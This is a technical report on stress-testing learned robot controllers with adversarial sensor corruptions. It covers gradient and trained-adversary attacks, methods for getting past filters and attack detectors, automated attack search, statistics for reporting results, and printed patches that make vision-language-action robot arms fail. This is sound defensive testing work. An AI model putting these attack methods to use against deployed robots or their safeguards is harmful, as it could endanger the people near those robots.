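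Comparing versions of a controller requires more care, because their ranking can reverse from one test to another. In the simulated robot results, the ordinary HalfCheetah controller scored 5,486 under random noise and the robust one scored 3,619. Under the learned adversary, the ordinary controller scored −660 and the robust one scored 3,028. A fixed test can show which version copes better with the corruptions it includes, but the comparison is fair only if neither version trained on them.

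Finally, random noise is a useful check on the attack itself. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the critic attack did less damage to the ordinary controllers than random noise with the same budget did. Such a result means the attack is weak, and the tester should fix it before using it to judge the controller.

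## Building an attack that adapts to the controller and its defences

An adaptive attack is a search for the allowed false readings that do the most harm. The tester chooses a measure of harm, looks for readings that increase it, and runs the controller on them. The searches that take the least computation treat each time step separately. Others plan over the whole episode, which takes far more simulation but can find failures that build up slowly. It makes sense to start with the single-step searches, because a controller that fails them needs no further attack.

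### Following the gradient at each step

Let L(o) be a measure of harm when the controller receives observation o. The gradient ∇L shows how L changes when each reading changes slightly. The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, is

δ = ε · sign(∇L(o)).

Each reading moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction increases L. If the controller were a weighted sum of its readings, this would be the worst case. Real networks curve, so the direction that looks harmful at the start may stop being harmful before the perturbation reaches its limit. The multi-step attack, projected gradient descent, therefore recomputes the gradient after each small step of size α:

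o_{k+1} = Π(o_k + α · sign(∇L(o_k))).

Π clips every reading back to within ε of its true value.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues use ten steps of ε/10, starting from the clean image. A pixel therefore reaches the limit of ε only if all ten steps move it in the same direction, and a single reversal leaves it at 0.8ε. Steps of ε/4 would let a pixel change direction and still reach the limit.

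The tester also has to choose L. An obvious choice is how much the command changes:

L(ô) = (π(o) − π(ô))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(o) − π(ô)),

where ô is the false reading, π gives the controller's average command, and Σ describes the random spread of its commands. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used this measure in their 2020 paper and pointed out a trap. At the clean observation the difference is zero, which is its minimum, so the gradient there is zero too and an attack that starts from that point has no direction to follow. They get round this by adding random noise to the steps.

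Two of the five objectives in *ARB4WM* also have zero gradient at the clean image, which is where its published procedure starts. Attacks using these objectives still did damage, so something must have supplied a gradient, perhaps the random sampling inside the agents. It is safer to start the attack from a random point within the budget and repeat it from several such points.

As the results on Ant showed, the largest change in the command need not cause the largest loss. In the 2020 tests on Walker2d, the attack designed to change the command most reduced an ordinary controller's return only from 4,620 to 4,469. Another attack, guided by an estimate of future reward, reduced the return to 914.

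The more damaging attack uses an action-value function, Q(s, a). This is the return the controller can expect if it issues command a in state s and then carries on as normal. The attacker looks for the false reading ŝ that minimises

Q(s, π(ŝ)).

The first slot must hold the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that an earlier version of the attack put the false reading in both slots, and that correcting this made the attack more successful. The earlier version measures how bad the command would be if the false reading were true. For example, if the false reading places a car in the left lane, steering right looks harmless, but the car may really be in the right lane, next to a wall.

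Many controllers come without a Q, and one left over from training may be inaccurate. The 2020 paper therefore trains a new one for the finished controller, in a method called Robust Sarsa. It runs the controller, records each state, command and reward, and minimises

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first sum fits Q to the recorded rewards. Here s′ and a′ are the next state and command, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The second sum, weighted by λ, penalises Q for changing sharply when the command changes slightly to â. Without this penalty, the attack could exploit errors in Q without harming the robot.

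Combining the two measures is also worth trying. The combined attack reduced the ordinary Hopper controller's return to 734, compared with 779 for Robust Sarsa alone and 1,505 for command size alone. On Walker2d, however, the combination was slightly weaker than Robust Sarsa alone.

### Planning over the whole episode

Even an attack with a perfect Q can miss damage that takes more than one false reading, because Q assumes that the controller will run undisturbed after the current step. In an invented example, a robot walks along a hall beside a drop and earns 1 point per step, with a discount of 0.9. In the hall, the attacker can make the robot slow down, which loses it half a point, or veer to the edge, which loses it nothing at that step. At the edge, clean readings bring the robot back to the hall with a full point, but a false reading makes it step off and earn nothing from then on.

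The formal model that Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, in which the attacker replaces the true state s with a reading from the set B(s), makes it possible to calculate the worst attack. They call it a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For a fixed controller π, the lowest expected return V satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

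Here π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the controller issues command a after seeing ŝ, p gives the probability of each next state, and R is the reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the true V. The table starts with the returns without an attack.

| Pass | Value in the hall | Value at the edge | Attacker's choice in the hall |
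|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 10 | None |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0 | Slow the robot |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Make it veer |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Make it veer |

The first pass is the same calculation as in the Q-based attack. It counts the edge as harmless, because an undisturbed robot would come back from there, so the attack slows the robot down. Repeating this attack at every step leaves a return of 5. The second pass accounts for the attacker still being present at the edge, and the return falls to 1.

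Nobody can run this calculation over every state of a real robot. But for a fixed controller without memory, the attacker's problem is itself an ordinary decision process. Its states are the plant's states, its actions are the false readings, and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. The probability of each next state is

p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a).

The best policy in this new process is the best attacker, so any standard reinforcement learning method can search for it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the adversary in their 2021 paper this way. At each step the adversary outputs a change Δ, and the software clips s + Δ to the allowed set before passing it to the controller. After each batch of steps, an algorithm such as PPO updates the adversary, while the controller's weights stay fixed.

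The mathematical guarantee covers only the exact solution, and a trained network may fall well short of it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore ran hundreds of adversaries with different settings against each controller and kept its lowest score.

The adversary's reward should match the failure event in the specification. If the specification counts falls, the adversary should receive 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. An adversary rewarded for reducing the controller's return may learn to make the robot walk slowly, since that is often easier than toppling it.

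Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, combine the two approaches. Their attack uses the gradient to set which way to push each reading and a trained network to select which readings to push hardest. They report that it reduced reward more and caused more falls than existing attacks. But the direction always comes from the immediate command error, so the attack can't choose a push that looks harmless at first but does damage later, like the veer to the edge.

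Their formula also seems to leave part of the budget unused. It multiplies the perturbation of the critical readings by β, the output of a sigmoid function whose input lies between 0 and 1. They write that β can approach 1, but the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the published formula moves no reading by more than about 73% of ε. A tester should log perturbation sizes to catch this kind of limit.

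### When the controller has memory

The result above requires a controller whose command depends only on the current reading. If the controller has a memory m, a false reading changes both the command and the memory. The same true state can then call for different attacks at different times. The attacker's problem becomes an ordinary decision process again if its state includes the memory:

m′ = F(m, ŝ), with the command drawn from π(·|m′).

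A white-box adversary should therefore observe both s and m. One that can't observe m faces a partially observable problem, so it should have its own memory.

Per-step gradient attacks can also miss harm caused by errors stored in the controller's memory. They usually measure L only at the current step, so they ignore a stored error that will matter twenty steps later. To include it, the tester would have to compute the gradient through all twenty memory updates and the plant's response, which requires a simulator that supplies gradients. Training an adversary does not require such a simulator.

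If the controller's memory is a stack of past frames, the attacker should perturb each frame once, when it arrives. Test software that re-optimises the perturbations across the whole stack at each step lets the attacker change frames the controller has already received, which makes the attack unrealistically strong.

Memory alone gave little protection in the 2021 tests. An ordinary Ant controller with a recurrent memory scored −513 under its most damaging attack, compared with −872 without memory. On HalfCheetah, the version with memory did worse, scoring −886 compared with −660 without it.

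Memory can make a controller much more robust against one known adversary. In a small grid world from the same paper, a controller with eight memory states almost eliminated the effect of an adversary that had trapped the original controller. But the researchers had computed the new controller for that adversary. A tester who sees such a result should train a new adversary against the new controller before concluding that it is generally robust.

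### Aiming at different parts of the controller

A controller with several internal parts offers several choices of L. *ARB4WM* defines five objectives for its Dreamer agents, in which one network (the actor) chooses the action from the internal state and another (the critic) uses the same state to estimate future reward. The last column gives the number of agent-task pairs, out of 80, in which each objective did the most damage.

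| Objective | What the attack increases | Strongest in |
|---|---|---|
| Action distribution | The divergence between the action probabilities for the clean and altered images | 12 |
| Entropy | The randomness of the chosen action | 28 |
| Value | The negative of the critic's estimate, so that the situation looks hopeless | 32 |
| Latent drift | The squared distance between the internal states for the clean and altered images | 4 |
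| Dynamics consistency | The divergence between the state inferred from the image and the state predicted from the past | 4 |

The success of the value attack is surprising. Zhang, Chen and colleagues warned against this objective in 2020 because it finds readings that look like a bad situation, which don't necessarily cause a bad command. In their tests, the attack barely affected the ordinary Walker2d controller. A Dreamer agent's actor also doesn't use the critic when choosing an action. The attack probably works because the actor and critic share the same internal state, so an image that distorts the critic's estimate also changes the actor's input.

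The entropy attack widens the distribution of the actor's commands, which matters if the controller samples its commands from that distribution. Many deployed controllers use the average command instead, so the extra spread has no direct effect. The tester should therefore attack the controller in the mode it will use in service.

The counts don't measure how much stronger the winning objective was. For the agent R2-Dreamer on the Control Suite tasks, the normalised area is between 0.350 and 0.421 under the five attacks and 0.819 under random noise, so almost any of the five would have exposed the weakness. The choice matters more on MetaWorld, where the area is 0.468 under the entropy attack and 0.651 under the dynamics attack. Latent drift and dynamics consistency, which won least often, were still the strongest in eight pairs between them. Running all five and keeping the worst result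 for each task takes five times as much compute as running one, which is practical for per-step attacks.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues present the objectives as a way to find out which component fails. For the reason just given, a successful value attack is not enough to conclude that the critic is the faulty part.

To find out which part fails, a tester can log all five quantities during every attack and check which of them changes before the robot starts to go wrong.

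### Attacking through a defence

If a filter d processes the observation before it reaches the controller, the attack has to maximise L(d(o + δ)). The simplest approach is to compute the gradient through both the controller and the filter, but this fails when the filter has no useful gradient.

For example, suppose a filter rounds readings to the nearest 0.1, the true reading is 0.42 and the attack can change it by at most 0.05. Without an attack, the controller receives 0.4. A tiny change in the reading leaves the filter's output at 0.4, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it leaves the reading unchanged. But the attack could raise the reading to 0.47, which rounds to 0.5, so the filter would turn a change of 0.05 into one of 0.1. A tester relying on the exact gradient would wrongly conclude that the filter had blocked the attack.

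The standard remedy is to run the real filter when computing the controller's response, but use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can be a filter that returns its input unchanged, so its gradient is 1. The attack then moves the reading upwards and reaches 0.47. JPEG compression also contains a rounding step, so the same method works for it. *ARB4WM* uses approximate gradients of this kind for its adaptive attacks.

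Random defences need a different treatment, because the gradient changes with every random draw. The attacker averages it over m draws:

∇L ≈ (1/m) Σ ∇L(d_i(o + δ)),

where d_i is the filter with its i-th set of random numbers. Suppose the true average gradient for a pixel is 1, and each draw adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. One draw gives the right sign only 63% of the time. Averaging 36 draws reduces the error to 0.5, and the sign is right 98% of the time. The defence must then use fresh random numbers in the actual run. If the test software reuses the attacker's draws, the attacker knows the future, and the test is too harsh.

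A detector adds a constraint. For the detector that Xiong, Eappen and colleagues built, let r(ô) be the largest difference between any single reading and its reconstruction, and let C be the difference that triggers the alarm. An attacker can then maximise

L(ô) − λ · max(0, r(ô) − C).

The penalty is zero while the reading stays below the threshold. If λ is too small, the attack sets off the alarm, and if it is too large, the attack is weaker than it could be, so the tester should try several values. This detector also has a memory, so a reading that passes now may raise an alarm a few steps later. The attack software therefore has to carry forward the detector's memory as well as the controller's.

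An attacker can sometimes do better by triggering the alarm than by avoiding it. The reading that triggers it could lead the denoiser to a harmful estimate. If an alarm stops the robot instead, the attacker may only want to cause constant false alarms. The tester should run attacks that avoid the alarm and attacks that trigger it, and keep the worse result.

A trained adversary can handle all of these defences without special gradients, because it is trained with the filter, the random draws and the detector as part of the plant. It is slower than the gradient attack, but if it does much more damage, the approximate gradients are probably poor.

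### Searching over attack settings

Each attack has settings, such as the number of steps and restarts, and a poor choice can make a fragile controller look robust. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice for agents like Dreamer. It looks up settings that worked on similar tasks, and a language model then proposes changes based on the results so far. Short "scout" runs give each candidate a rough score, and the most promising ones get a longer "confirm" run.

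The confirm runs matter because the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck. Suppose twenty settings all topple a robot 30% of the time, and each gets five scout runs. There is a 46% chance that at least one of them topples it four or five times. A tester who reported that result would claim a fall rate of 80% or more. Confirm runs with fresh random seeds would bring the figure back to about 30%. *WMAttack* may show a trace of this effect. In an experiment that removed parts of the method, all four versions had a smaller average reward drop in the final result than in the first round. For the full version, it went from 0.770 to 0.665.

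The main results compare the method with random search and with an adapted version of Claudini, an automated search built to attack language models. The reward drop is the loss of return divided by one plus the absolute value of the clean return.

| Tasks | Random search | Claudini-style search | WMAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | 0.446 | 0.497 | 1.034 |
| 20 Control Suite tasks | 0.352 | 0.319 | 0.682 |

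Much of the Atari average comes from one game, Private Eye, where the drop is 7.146. Without that game, the three averages are 0.413, 0.418 and 0.789, so WMAttack still does nearly twice as much damage as either of the others.

It isn't clear how much of WMAttack's advantage comes from better searching. The searches could also change the perturbation budget, and Guo and colleagues don't report a comparison at equal budgets. All methods had the same official range, 2 to 20 brightness levels out of 255. WMAttack's best Atari settings used 20 or more in 14 of the 26 games, and six of them exceeded the stated maximum, with one at 26. If the other searches settled on smaller budgets, part of WMAttack's advantage comes from larger perturbations. On the Control Suite, WMAttack's best settings all used a budget of 10, but the published results don't include the budgets the other two searches chose.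 WMAttack also took longer there, at 120 minutes per task compared with 55 and 59 for the other two.

A deployment test should run a separate search for each budget size in the specification, keeping the budget fixed and varying everything else. If the budget can vary too, the search will tend to move towards the largest one, and the tester will learn little about the smaller ones.

The search should also rank attacks by the damage they do. WMAttack's score subtracts penalties for computing time and variable results. On a task where a four-legged robot runs, it selected an attack with a drop of 0.643, although another attack in the same search had reached 0.925. The penalties make sense for keeping a large benchmark practical to run, but a robot's owner would want to know about the more damaging attack.

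### An attacker paid only for failed recovery

The attacks so far are designed to do as much harm as possible during the episode. A recovery test needs an attack designed to leave the controller unable to recover once the corruption stops. These goals can conflict, as in this invented example of two attacks on a walking robot.

| Attack | Points lost during corruption | Points lost after release |
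|---|---|---|
| Makes the robot stand still | 30 | 0 |
| Slowly turns it towards a staircase | 2 | 20 |

An adversary rewarded for the total loss will choose the first attack, so the tester will see the robot recover perfectly and miss the failure to recover fully that the second attack would have revealed.

The right objective follows from the fact that the attacker can do nothing after the release. Let x be the plant's state and m the controller's memory at that moment. Define W(x, m) as the probability that the controller, with clean observations from then on, fails to meet the specification's terms of recovery. The attacker's only task is to steer the plant and the memory to a point where W is high. With j corrupted steps left, the highest probability it can achieve is U_j, where

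U_0(x, m) = W(x, m),

U_j(x, m) = max over ŝ in B(x) of E[U_{j−1}(x′, m′)].

E is the average over any randomness in the plant and controller. This is the earlier calculation with all the reward moved to the end, so the same training loop applies. After the release, the software stops altering the observations, waits for the recovery deadline and holding time to pass, and gives the adversary a reward of 1 if the robot hasn't recovered. The adversary also needs the number of corrupted steps remaining as an input, because a corruption that is useful at the start may be useless on the last step.

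The adversary learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end of the exposure. Restorable checkpoints can help, because the tester can save many states at the release, run each one forward with clean observations, and train a network Ŵ to predict which ones fail to recover. The adversary then receives a reward of Ŵ(next) − Ŵ(current) at each step. Over the whole exposure these rewards sum to Ŵ(end) − Ŵ(start), and the adversary has no control over the start, so the best strategy is the same as with a single reward of Ŵ at the end. The adversary will probably find states where Ŵ is wrong, so the tester should label those states with real runs and retrain Ŵ. Only real runs should count in the final result.

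The tester also has to choose the attacker's reward for a fall before the release. A reward of 0 gives the attacker a reason to keep the robot upright until the release, as a recovery test requires, whereas a reward of 1 would turn this back into an ordinary attack. The attacker's objective shouldn't be the failure rate among robots still standing, because the attacker could maximise that rate by toppling every robot except one that is certain to fail later.

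This objective is a proposal, not an established method. The first-half attacks in *ARB4WM* come close, but they maximise the same per-step objectives as the full-length attacks, without accounting for the release. An older attack by Lin and others, mentioned in the 2020 paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, may be closer still. It lures an agent to a chosen target state, so it would serve the same purpose if the tester chose a state from which the controller can't return. The tester would have to know such a state beforehand.

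On the one-variable plant, the ordinary attacker and the post-release attacker would both choose the constant offset. They may choose very different attacks if the controller has a long memory or the task involves objects that can be dropped. Comparing recovery after each attack would show how much testing with the ordinary attack overestimates it.

### Signs that an attack is too weak

When a controller survives an attack, either the controller is robust or the attack is poor. Several inexpensive checks help to tell these apart.

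| What the tester sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| More steps don't increase the damage | The attack has converged, or it is stuck | Random starts, other step sizes, another objective |
| A larger budget does less damage | The optimiser is failing | Start from the best perturbation at the smaller budget |
| An unlimited budget causes no failures | The corruption isn't reaching the network, or the task doesn't need the sensor | Log the network's inputs |
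| Random noise does as much damage | The gradients or the estimate of future reward are useless | A different objective, or a trained adversary |
| A perturbation made on another controller does more damage | The gradients of the tested controller are misleading | Approximate gradients, or start from the transferred perturbation |

Most of these checks rely on the fact that giving an attacker more options can't weaken its best attack. A larger perturbation budget includes every perturbation allowed by a smaller one, so the controller's true worst-case performance can't improve as the budget grows. A white-box attacker can also use random noise or a perturbation made for another controller, so neither should beat a good white-box attack.

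The first check is the least conclusive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attacked their most robust Atari agents with 50 steps instead of 10 and found no further loss of reward. This suggests that 10 steps were enough for that attack, but an attack stuck on a flat spot would give the same result. Logging L helps distinguish the two cases. If L rises steeply and then levels off, the attack has probably converged, and if L never rises, the attack has made no progress.

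To test the unlimited budget, the tester can replace the readings with zeros or with readings from a different episode. A balancing robot with meaningless tilt readings should fall. If it stays up, either the test is faulty or the controller is using another sensor to balance.

An attack may also appear harmless because the controller already gets the lowest possible score without it. In *WMAttack*, every type of attack produced a drop of exactly zero on the Atari game Freeway and on a pendulum swing-up task, although the attacks changed about half of the agents' actions. These agents most likely scored zero without any attack. A tester should exclude such tasks from averages because they make the controller look more robust.

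### When to stop

If the controller fails its criterion under an attack within the specification, and fresh runs confirm the result, the search can stop. One confirmed attack is enough. A controller that keeps passing is harder, because no number of failed attacks proves that none would succeed. The tester needs a stopping rule, written down before the search starts. A reasonable one for each cell of the specification would be:

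1. Run the per-step attacks with every objective that applies, from several random starts, through all the defences.
2. Train adversaries on the failure event, and on failed recovery if the corruption stops, each with several seeds and settings.
3. Repair the attack until it passes all the checks in the table.
4. Continue with new seeds and settings until 30 attempts in a row have failed to raise the confirmed failure rate by more than a stated margin, such as one percentage point.

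The number 30 comes from the probability that every attempt fails. *WMAttack* notes that if each attempt independently has probability p of finding an effective attack, a batch of b attempts finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^b. If p were above 9.5%, thirty failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For ten failures to be that unlikely, p would have to be above 26%, so a tester who stops at ten could miss an attack that one attempt in five would find.

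The calculation covers only more attempts with the same type of attack, so the tester should save the controller, the defences and the test software, and repeat the search when somebody publishes a stronger attack.

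## Counting runs, reporting results and moving to hardware

After the search for attacks ends, the tester has to report how often the controller fails under the strongest attack found. A finite number of runs can only narrow this failure rate to a range, which is often wider than people expect.

### What no failures in 20 runs means

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

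(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a controller completes 20 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 13.9%. A controller with a higher failure rate would complete 20 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. With 300 runs and no failures, the limit is 1.0%. For a large number of runs n, the limit is close to 3/n.

The walking robot's specification allows falls in under 2% of runs. Showing this takes 149 runs without a fall, or 236 runs with one fall. But a good controller that falls in 0.5% of runs would get through 149 runs without a fall only 47% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the tester can allow 12 falls and still show a rate under 2%, and the same controller would pass 99.8% of the time. Simulated runs take little effort, so it makes sense to do 1,000.

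The calculation applies only to the controller, software, range of starting states, corruption and attack used in the runs. Observing no failures in 300 runs with random noise gives no upper bound on the failure rate under an optimised attack, because the attack changes p.

The runs also have to be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that an episode of 1,000 steps is still one trial. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, doesn't reset the simulator between jobs, so each job begins in the state earlier jobs left. Its statistical unit is therefore the whole run, and counting jobs separately would make the results look more certain than they are.

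For rates in the middle of the range, recent guidance asks for about 100 runs. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives a margin of about ±30 percentage points for 10 runs at a success rate of 50%, and recommends at least 100 runs per task, which cuts the margin to about ±10. For 10 runs at 90%, it gives ±19 points, which would put the upper end at 109%. The Wilson interval avoids this. With s successes in n runs, p̂ = s/n and z = 1.96, its ends are

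[2np̂ + z² ± z√(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²)] / [2(n + z²)].

Nine successes in ten runs then give a range from 60% to 98%.

Published robot experiments rarely reach 100 runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 that tested a real robot, 19 did not report the number of runs. Among papers that reported the number of runs per condition, the most common number was 10.

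### Comparing controllers on the same starts

When two controllers run from the same starting states, McNemar's test compares them using only the starts where one falls and the other stays up, because the rest don't help to tell them apart. If the controllers were equally good, each would fall in about half of these starts. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points with the usual 80% power. This assumes that outcomes differ in 30% of pairs, a figure that Abuelsamen acknowledges the literature doesn't report.

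A bootstrap interval shows how large the difference between the controllers could be. The tester draws starts at random from those tested, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. Both controllers' results are kept together for each start, which preserves the pairing. The tester recalculates the difference, repeats the procedure 10,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If several runs share a task, an operator or a working day, the tester should draw those runs as a group instead of drawing starts individually.

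The bootstrap fails when a controller never fell, because every redrawn set also contains no falls and the interval is 0% to 0%, however few runs there were. The exact limit from the start of this section is appropriate in that case.

On hardware, testers often want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Repeating an ordinary test after every run and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give a method that allows early stopping. It works like a bet that starts with a stake of 1. After each pair of runs, the stake X changes to

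X(1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)),

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old controllers' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is the share of the stake at risk, chosen from earlier results only. If the new controller is no better, the stake isn't expected to grow, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop and declare the new controller better once it does. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

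On existing evaluation data, the method needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests of a fixed size. Some of the saving comes from giving partial credit for unfinished tasks. Safety tests should use partial credit with care, because a robot that completes 90% of its route and then falls on someone could still score highly. Stopping early makes the usual confidence interval for the failure rate invalid.

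### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

An evaluation seed changes the starting state or the noise but keeps the controller's weights the same, whereas a training seed produces a different controller. A deployment decision usually concerns one set of weights, so the tester needs to run only that controller, with many evaluation seeds.

Supporting a claim about a training method requires testing several separately trained controllers. If three controllers trained by the same method fell in 1%, 2% and 15% of runs, for example, running each one 10,000 times would measure those rates precisely but would hardly help to predict how often a fourth would fall. Abuelsamen recommends reporting the results of three training seeds as a range, not as a confidence interval.

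Retraining a controller to fix a weakness also invalidates the test, because the result is a new controller whose failure rate has to be measured again.

### Choosing the attack and reporting the result on different starts

The highest of many noisy attack results is partly luck, as in the earlier example of twenty equally good attack settings. A controller tested against more attacks will therefore tend to look worse than an equally good one tested against fewer.

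The remedy is to divide the starting states into two sets before the search. The tester picks the strongest attack on the first set, runs only that attack on the second, and publishes the rate from the second. A trained adversary mustn't have been trained on the second set either. If the tester sees the result and goes back to try more attacks, the tester needs new starting states for the next result.

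The tester should choose the attack separately for each controller and each cell of the specification. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six optimised patches and a random one on four suites of simulated tasks, with 100 episodes for each combination. The controller FastWAM succeeded in 49% of episodes on the Spatial suite under the patch that did the most damage on average, but in only 39% under another patch. A third patch did the most damage on the Long suite, where FastWAM succeeded in 9% of episodes, but on Spatial it did no more damage than the random patch (58% success under the third patch, 55% under the random one).

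Even so, 100 episodes are too few to show which patch is strongest on Spatial. If the episodes are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between 49% and 39% runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points. If a tester took the lowest number in each row, the choice would partly reflect chance.

### Two walking controllers compared

Controllers A and B in this example are invented, and both drive the walking robot from the specification. The gyroscope bias is limited to 0.3 radians per second. Each test uses the same 1,000 starts, and the attacks were chosen using 500 other starts. Each controller faces its own trained adversary.

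Unlike Controller B, Controller A subtracts a running average from its gyroscope readings, which removes a constant bias within a few seconds. A robot recovers if it meets the specification's terms within 3 seconds of the release. The table's recovery figures cover only robots still standing at the release.

| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias to the end: falls | 8 (0.8%) | 45 (4.5%) |
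| Constant bias for 0.2 s: recovered | 991 of 1,000 (99.1%) | 994 of 1,000 (99.4%) |
| Constant bias for 1 s: recovered | 931 of 1,000 (93.1%) | 987 of 999 (98.8%) |
| Constant bias for 5 s: recovered | 744 of 998 (74.5%) | 969 of 993 (97.6%) |
| Adaptive attack to the end: falls | 160 (16.0%) | 62 (6.2%) |
| Adaptive attack for 0.2 s: recovered | 985 of 1,000 (98.5%) | 992 of 1,000 (99.2%) |
| Adaptive attack for 1 s: recovered | 852 of 998 (85.4%) | 975 of 998 (97.7%) |
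| Adaptive attack for 5 s: recovered | 539 of 962 (56.0%) | 955 of 990 (96.5%) |

Under a constant bias that never stops, A is clearly better than B. Both controllers fell from the same 5 starts, only A fell from 3 others, and only B fell from another 40. B's fall rate is 3.7 percentage points higher than A's, with a 95% interval from about 2.4 to 5.0. The upper limit on A's fall rate is 1.4%, so A also meets the 2% criterion.

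B recovers better than A, and the gap grows with longer exposure. A's filter keeps subtracting the absorbed bias after the release, which is the after-effect of running averages described earlier.

The adaptive attack reverses the conclusion about lasting corruption but not the one about recovery. The attacker waits until A's average has adjusted to a bias of +0.3, then switches the bias to −0.3. This leaves A with an error of 0.6, twice what the attacker could add directly. A alone falls from 120 of the starts and B alone from 22, so B leads by 9.8 points (7.5 to 12.1).

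Which controller is better depends on where the robot will work. A is the right choice in a sealed tunnel that no attacker can reach. Recovery hardly matters there because a faulty gyroscope stays faulty until the robot returns. B is better in a public building, where someone could attack the gyroscope with a loudspeaker, but it still falls in 6.2% of runs if the attack never stops. It meets the specification at this bias only if something limits the exposure to five seconds, such as a backup gyroscope that takes over. The tester would then have to test the switch to the backup as well, since an attacker could try to delay it.

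Averaging the eight rows into one robustness score would hide all of this. It would favour B even for the tunnel.

### The table a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer needs enough detail to tell what the tester tried and how much of the result could be due to chance. The table below covers controller B under the five-second adaptive attack, and a full report would include a similar table for every cell.

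| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller | Checksum of the weights; list of corruptions met in training |
| Software running with it | Gyroscope filter, with its version; no attack detector |
| Corruption | Pitch gyroscope, up to 0.3 rad/s, for 5 s |
| Attacker | White-box; trained through the filter; rewarded for failed recovery |
| Search | 60 attacks, of which the last 30 brought no improvement |
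| Result on the 500 selection starts | 24 of 495 standing robots did not recover (4.8%) |
| Falls on the 1,000 reporting starts | 10 before release (upper limit 1.7%) |
| Failed recoveries on the reporting starts | 35 of 990 standing robots (upper limit 4.7%) |
| Same starts, no corruption | 2 falls |
| Same starts, random noise of the same size | 4 falls, 6 failed recoveries |
| Recovery time | Median 0.9 s over all runs; no run cut short |
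| Solvability check | Reference controller completed 97 of 100 runs |
| Excluded runs | None |
| Hardware | 20 runs, no falls (upper limit 13.9%) |

The counts matter more than the percentages, because a reader can calculate a confidence interval from 35 of 990 but not from "3.5%". The noise row shows that the attack was working, since random errors of the same size did much less harm. The list of excluded runs is also worth checking, because dropping a few crashes as "software errors" could easily turn a fail into a pass.

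### What simulation leaves out

Sensor readings on real hardware arrive late. With fresh readings, the uncapped one-variable plant from the start of the report halves its error at every step. With readings one step old, the error shrinks by only about 23% a step on average. With readings two steps old, the error slowly grows even with perfect sensors, so a controller that passed every test in a simulator without delays would fail on hardware. A recovery deadline measured in such a simulator is therefore likely to be too optimistic.

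A filter that averages the last four readings cancels an attack that reverses its sign at every step, but it passes a constant bias unchanged and delays the information by 1.5 steps on average. A real robot with such a filter may thus resist an attack that worked in simulation but recover more slowly from another. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) suggests that mechanical redundancy and smoothing of the arm's path can partly make up for wrong decisions on a real robot.

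**Actuator limits.** A motor produces less torque when it is hot or its battery is low. If the capped plant's motor loses 10% of its maximum torque, the point of no return moves from 1 to 0.9, and the plant can no longer recover from a state of −0.949.

A physical adversarial patch changes shape in the image as the camera moves, and disappears when the arm passes in front of it. Liu and colleagues simulate both effects. Printing and lighting also alter the patch's colours. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) made adversarial objects in simulation that still misled a real robot, though lighting, shadows and print quality made them slightly less effective.

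These differences can raise or lower a result, sometimes by a lot. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded at the same task 6 times out of 50 in simulation and 47 times out of 50 on the real arm.

### Attacks on real robots

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the first attack of this kind on a physical robot. They trained a small wheeled robot, the Anki Vector, to drive around an enclosure by camera, then printed a patch designed to make it choose the worst action. They tested the patch at five positions, with the robot at 50 viewing angles. The white-box patch succeeded 55% of the time from directly in front and 33% to 48% elsewhere. The black-box version succeeded 50% of the time from directly in front and 29% to 38% elsewhere.

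These rates measure wrong decisions at different angles, not failed journeys. The robot chose between only three actions, so the result doesn't transfer directly to continuous commands. Several percentages don't correspond to a whole number out of 50, so the number of measurements is unclear.

Recent studies on robot arms count failed tasks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assume an attacker who sees only the beginning of the task, by default the first 40 steps. The attack finds the part of the image that the controller attends to most while processing its instruction. It then optimises a patch for that place to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and make the arm's path more curved. The patch stays there for the rest of the task. On a real ROKAE arm, with an 18 cm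 printed patch and 50 trials per condition, task success fell from 72% to 12% in one comparison and from 58% to 8% in another.

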